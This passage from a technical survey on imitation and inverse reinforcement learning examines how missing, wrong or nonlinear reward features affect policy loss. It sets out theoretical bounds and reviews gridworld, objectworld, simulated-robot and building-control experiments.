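Without the square root, the last term is the usual penalty for representation error. When H = 100 and ε_R = 0.05, a learner whose divergence from the expert is 0.1 reduces that penalty from 10 to about 2.2. Once the divergence exceeds 2, Pinsker's inequality no longer reduces the penalty. With 100 roads instead of two, for example, the fitted policy takes the good one only 1% of the time, so the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and the loss is 9.8, almost the full 9.9.

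The guarantees above compare the learner with the expert's actual behavior. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) considers an expert who follows a slightly wrong reward. It shows that the learner's shortfall from the best policy under the intended reward then includes a term proportional to the expert's own shortfall, which more demonstrations cannot remove.

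### The cost of competing with the best policy in the class

A learner that fits policies directly faces the same irreducible misfit, and it may also fail to find the best candidate. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how close an algorithm can come. They measure misfit by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over episodes, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. If totals lie in a range of width W, the policy loss is at most W times the unsquared distance. Their agnostic guarantee for a policy class has the form

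(learner's squared distance) ≤ C · (smallest squared distance in the class) + (sampling error)

and the question is how small C can be.

Ordinary cloning, which picks the candidate that makes the recorded actions most probable, has no finite C in general. Suppose the expert makes an emergency stop in one episode in a thousand. One candidate drives exactly like the expert but never makes emergency stops, and another picks every action at random. The first candidate's policy loss is at most a thousandth of the range W. But once the data contain an emergency stop, it assigns the recorded actions a probability of zero, and cloning picks the random driver instead.

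Even when no candidate assigns such extreme probabilities, C can grow in proportion to the episode length H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth affects every method that minimises a sum of losses over individual steps, including methods that query the expert during training. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, its policy loss is at most 1% of the range, but with C = 100 the learner's loss is only guaranteed to be at most 10%.

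The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. A different estimator, which compares candidates over whole episodes much as STILE does, achieves a constant C whatever the episode length, but it requires solving a min-max problem, which is impractical for large classes. This difficulty is partly unavoidable. Rohatgi and colleagues consider policies that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant for these policies, or even make it grow more slowly than every positive power of H. With two actions per step, they can reduce C to about H/K for any fixed K, using computation that increases with K.

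Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*. If both sides of the guarantee use KL divergence instead of squared Hellinger distance, ordinary cloning achieves a C arbitrarily close to 1 for any episode length H. Only the sampling error grows with H, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable. They regard the growth of C in the earlier result as an artefact of using squared Hellinger distance.

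The improvement in policy loss is smaller than it looks, because the smallest KL divergence in the class can be much larger than the smallest squared Hellinger distance. The theorem assumes that the expert's probability for an action is never more than e^G times a candidate's. Over H steps, a candidate's KL divergence can then be up to 2 + GH times its squared Hellinger distance, so restating the guarantee in terms of Hellinger distance reintroduces the factor of H. In the emergency-stop example, the nearly perfect candidate has infinite KL divergence, so a guarantee relative to the smallest KL divergence does not require the learner to match that candidate's performance.

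## What experiments show about missing or wrong features

To test the effect of missing features, an experiment must use a known true reward, deliberately restrict what the learner sees, and measure policy loss under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 experiments do not meet these conditions, because the rewards in their gridworld were exactly linear in the features and their driving study had no stated reward.

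Later driving studies have the same limitation. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, trained a neural network to imitate several human driving styles in a simulator. In the "evasive" style, the human demonstrations averaged 149.5 km/h and the learned policy 110.4 km/h. Without a true reward, we can't tell how much value the policy lost by driving slower.

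Records of expert decisions, such as those of clinicians, usually lack a true reward too. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a partial substitute. Its method assumes that the experts acted almost optimally and estimates how much unrecorded information would be needed to explain their decisions. A large estimate is a reason for caution, but it does not measure policy loss.

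### Random views of a gridworld

Haug and colleagues met all three conditions. They used 20-by-20 grids in which each 2-by-2 block of cells had its own feature, and drew random weights for the 100 features. The teacher followed an optimal policy. The learner saw the features only through a random matrix with between 1 and 100 rows, and used Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm to match the teacher's feature expectations as seen through that matrix. Haug and colleagues drew five matrices for each number of rows, for 500 learners in total, and ran the test at three discount factors.

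Each learner's score ranges from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best. A score of 0.5 is poor, because a policy chosen without any knowledge of the reward scores 0.5 on average if positive and negative weights are equally likely. This average follows from the fact that reversing the sign of every weight turns a score of x into 1 − x.

The scores varied less at lower teaching risk, which is consistent with the theory. But many learners with a high teaching risk also did well, and a rough calculation shows that the bound barely constrains their loss. A random view with ℓ rows typically leaves a teaching risk of about √(1 − ℓ/100), which is 0.71 for 50 rows. With γ = 0.9, the feature expectations of two policies can be up to 14.1 apart, so the bound on the loss is about 10. If the weights come from a normal distribution and are rescaled to length 1, the best block gives a reward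 of about 0.25 per step and the worst about −0.25, so no two policies differ in value by more than about 5. The bound drops below 5 only when the learner has at least about 88 rows.

Less discounting made it easier for the learner to do well when the teaching risk was high. Haug and colleagues explain that with little discounting, the learner only needs to know where one good block is, even if it is far away, whereas heavy discounting rewards reaching a good block quickly.

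### Why average losses are milder than the worst case

The teaching-risk bound is exact for some rewards, but random weights almost never produce them. Suppose the learner sees 20 of the 100 block features, and the teacher walks to the best block and stays there. If that block is hidden, the learner can only tell that the teacher avoids the 20 visible blocks, so it matches the teacher by settling in any of the 80 hidden ones. The table gives the learner's loss for γ = 0.9, ignoring the time spent walking. The average assumes that the learner is equally likely to end up in each hidden block.

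| True reward | Average loss | Largest loss | Teaching-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights on all 100 blocks | 2.5 | 5 | 12.6 |
| One goal and one hazard, both hidden | 7.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Random weights spread the reward thinly over all the blocks. With one goal and one hazard, the weights are 0.71 and −0.71, and a learner that settles on the hazard has a loss exactly equal to the bound. Many real tasks have a few outcomes that matter far more than the rest, so tests with random weights probably understate how large the loss can be.

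The average losses are also lower than the worst case because the learner is not designed to pick the worst matching policy. In the five-cell gridworld, choosing at random between the best policy and its mirror image gives half the average loss of always choosing the mirror image.

The kind of restriction matters too. Suppose the learner again sees 20 numbers, but each is a weighted sum of all 100 features, with independent, normally distributed random weights. The typical teaching risk is still about 0.89. Each block now corresponds to a random point in 20 dimensions, and almost every one of these 100 points is a corner of their convex hull, which means that no weighted average of the other points can reproduce it. If the teacher stays in one block, there is therefore a probability of about 99% that the learner can match the teacher only by going to the same block, in which case it loses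 nothing, whatever the reward.

Such blended views would explain good scores at a high teaching risk. They would also give another reason why less discounting helps. With less discounting, the walk to the block takes up a smaller share of the discounted time, so the teacher's feature expectations lie closer to a corner. A car without a sensor for some hazard is more like the learner with 80 hidden blocks.

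### Choosing which feature to add

Even where the teaching risk is a poor predictor of loss, it can be a good guide to which feature a learner needs next. Haug and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids with γ = 0.9. In each round, the teacher gave the learner one more feature from a random set of 70, and the learner trained a new policy. They compared three ways of choosing the feature:

- the one that reduces the teaching risk most
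- the one that gives the best performance when the teacher simulates the learner with each candidate
- a random one

Choosing features by teaching risk worked much better than choosing them at random. Simulating the learner to choose them worked slightly better still, but it took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. Even with that knowledge, the simulated and real learners may find policies that match the teacher equally well but have very different values.

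In smaller grids of 25 blocks, a few had large positive or negative rewards and the rest had rewards close to zero. The learner began with a random five-dimensional view. In most of 100 runs, the first feature chosen by teaching risk was for one of the two high-reward blocks or one of the two obstacles.

### Rewards that are not linear in the features

In Haug and colleagues' tests, the reward was linear in features that the learner could not fully observe. Levine and colleagues instead gave the learner all the relevant features and made the reward nonlinear. Their "objectworld" is a 32-by-32 grid containing coloured objects. The reward is positive near objects of both of two particular colours, negative near only the first colour, and zero elsewhere. As in the police example, whether one feature raises or lowers the reward depends on the other. If the rewards are 1, −1 and 0, a linear reward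 with one yes/no feature for each colour is off by at least 1/2 somewhere, even with a constant added.

Their own method models the reward as a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that gives similar rewards to states with similar features. They compared it with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the linear method with an entropy bonus analysed in the previous section. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process method produced policies as good as those trained on the true reward. The maximum entropy method improved with more data but remained worse than the Gaussian process method. The projection algorithm and MWAL did worse still.

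On the simulated highway with police, the results depended on how the designer had written the features. With many yes/no features for distance, the linear method was only modestly worse than the Gaussian process method on the roads where both had learned, but much worse when Levine and colleagues applied the learned rewards to new roads. A linear reward can apparently fit one road well by using features that happen to coincide with the right behaviour there. With continuous features, the linear method had trouble even on the original roads.

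These comparisons do not quite test feature matching, because Levine and colleagues scored the best deterministic policy for each fitted reward. They did this to avoid penalising methods that do not model random behaviour. The maximum entropy method, however, matches the expert's feature expectations with a randomised policy, and the best deterministic policy for the same reward may not match them. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses objectworld, with 50 objects and 16 runs per condition, but evaluates both deterministic and randomised policies. It compares the linear method with neural-network rewards and rewards based on distances.

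*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) compares linear and kernel-based rewards in a small problem where each agent responds to the behaviour of a large population. The policy error was 11.60% with a linear reward of 10 parameters and 0.10% with a kernel-based reward of 12 parameters. Both methods had converged, so the gap reflects the limits of the linear reward rather than too little training. But the kernel method had an adjustable term centred on each of the eight state–action pairs, so it could represent any reward on them. The error is also a distance between action probabilities, which can be large without any loss of value.

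*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies how many basis functions a learner shares across tasks. Recovery worsened gradually with too few and stopped improving with too many. In a simulated recommender system, it stopped improving at four, the true number of independent reward features. In a driving task and a room-navigation task, it kept improving as the number rose. The paper treats this as an indirect check on the linear assumption, since a nonlinear reward requires more basis functions.

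### Feature matching on simulated robots

The largest losses appear in tests on simulated robots. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which introduced GAIL, compares its learned discriminator with two methods that use fixed basis functions. One matches feature expectations, and the other restricts the weights as MWAL does. All three methods used the same policy network and the same amount of interaction with the simulator.

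The table below rescales their results so that a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. It uses the largest set of demonstrations for each robot, with about 50 steps per demonstration.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Feature matching | MWAL's weights | GAIL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 17% | 24% | 108% | 84% |
| Hopper | 25 | 93% | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| Walker | 25 | 65% | 70% | 102% | 24% |
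| Ant | 25 | −118% | −74% | 98% | 77% |
| Humanoid | 240 | 54% | 53% | 108% | 59% |

On three simpler control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the methods with fixed basis functions mostly came close to the expert. On the four-legged Ant task, feature matching did worse than acting at random, and its raw score fell from −2,053 with four demonstrations to −5,122 with 25. The expert scored 4,228.

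Ho and Ermon argue that linear classes are often too restrictive unless someone designs the basis functions very carefully. Their results are consistent with that but do not establish it. The paper does not list the basis functions, so a reader cannot check whether the true reward lies in their span. It also does not report how closely each learner matched the expert's feature expectations, and a learner that does worse than random may have failed to match them.

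An earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues shows how large that failure can be. An agent moved around a plane, catching some targets and avoiding others. The true cost was a weighted sum of basis functions that the learner also had, so there was no representation error. Ho and colleagues trained policies with two optimisers. One, based on trust region policy optimisation, limits how much each update can change the policy. The other follows a simpler, much noisier gradient estimate.

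| Optimiser | Excess cost over the expert |
|---|---|
| Trust region | 2.4 to 4.5 |
| Simple policy gradient | About 228 |

Changing the optimiser increased the loss at least fiftyfold when the features stayed the same and the reward was a linear function of them. Ho and Ermon avoided this confound by using trust-region updates for all three methods, but the same optimiser may still work better with one learning signal than with another.

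The effect of the features is also hard to separate from the effects of sample size and policy class. A learner with few demonstrations may match the wrong totals, and a neural network may be unable to represent any policy that matches the right ones. For the larger robots, Ho and Ermon's averages cover 50 episodes from a single trained policy, so they do not show how much results would vary if training were repeated. These problems are much smaller in Haug and colleagues' grid experiments because the learner knew the environment and could plan in it, but the grids are far simpler.

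*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) applies feature matching to neural-network policies. It trains the policy on a reward whose weights are proportional to the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's, as in the projection algorithm.

### Wrong reward features in a building-control task

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, November 2026) deliberately tests several kinds of wrong features, but uses the inferred reward for a different purpose. It studies problems with a leader and a follower. In its building task, the leader sets the insulation and airflow of eight zones, and the follower then runs the heating and cooling to suit its own preferences. The leader infers the follower's reward from its behaviour and uses it to predict how the follower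 would respond to other settings. The score is the leader's return, with penalties for insulation costs, control effort and uneven temperatures.

The follower's true reward is a weighted sum of squared temperature deviations and squared control inputs. With the right features, the leader's return was −129.59 ± 0.88. The last column gives changes relative to that return.

| What the leader assumed | Leader's return | Change |
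|---|---|---|
| No interactions between zones, though the true reward had some | −128.40 ± 1.68 to −129.45 ± 2.33 | +1.2 to +0.1 |
| Wrong fixed weights on three features | −129.94 ± 1.94 | −0.4 |
| Two redundant features | −131.84 ± 1.60 | −2.3 |
| Five redundant features | −130.92 ± 0.99 | −1.3 |
| True fixed weights on the three most important features | −141.43 ± 2.50 | −11.8 |
| No response by the follower to new settings | −153.21 | −23.6 |

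In the first row, adding interactions also changes the follower's objective, so the reference comes from a slightly different problem. The paper reports five random seeds per condition in its text but three in its figure caption. With so few runs, most of the changes are too small to distinguish from noise.

The three wrong weights were all 1 instead of 8, 3 and 8. They did little harm because Kusaka and colleagues chose the three features that varied least in the follower's behaviour, and their method already discards directions on which the data provide little information. Wrong weights on features that varied a lot would probably have done more harm.

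The leader did worse with three correct weights than with three wrong ones, so its return depends only loosely on the accuracy of the inferred reward. In the test with interactions, a leader that knew the follower's exact reward scored only between −171 and −156. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being steeper than the inferred one, which destabilises the leader's optimisation. A smoother reward doesn't help an imitator if the wrong policy maximises it. Measuring policy loss here would require training a new controller on the inferred reward and scoring it under the follower's true reward.
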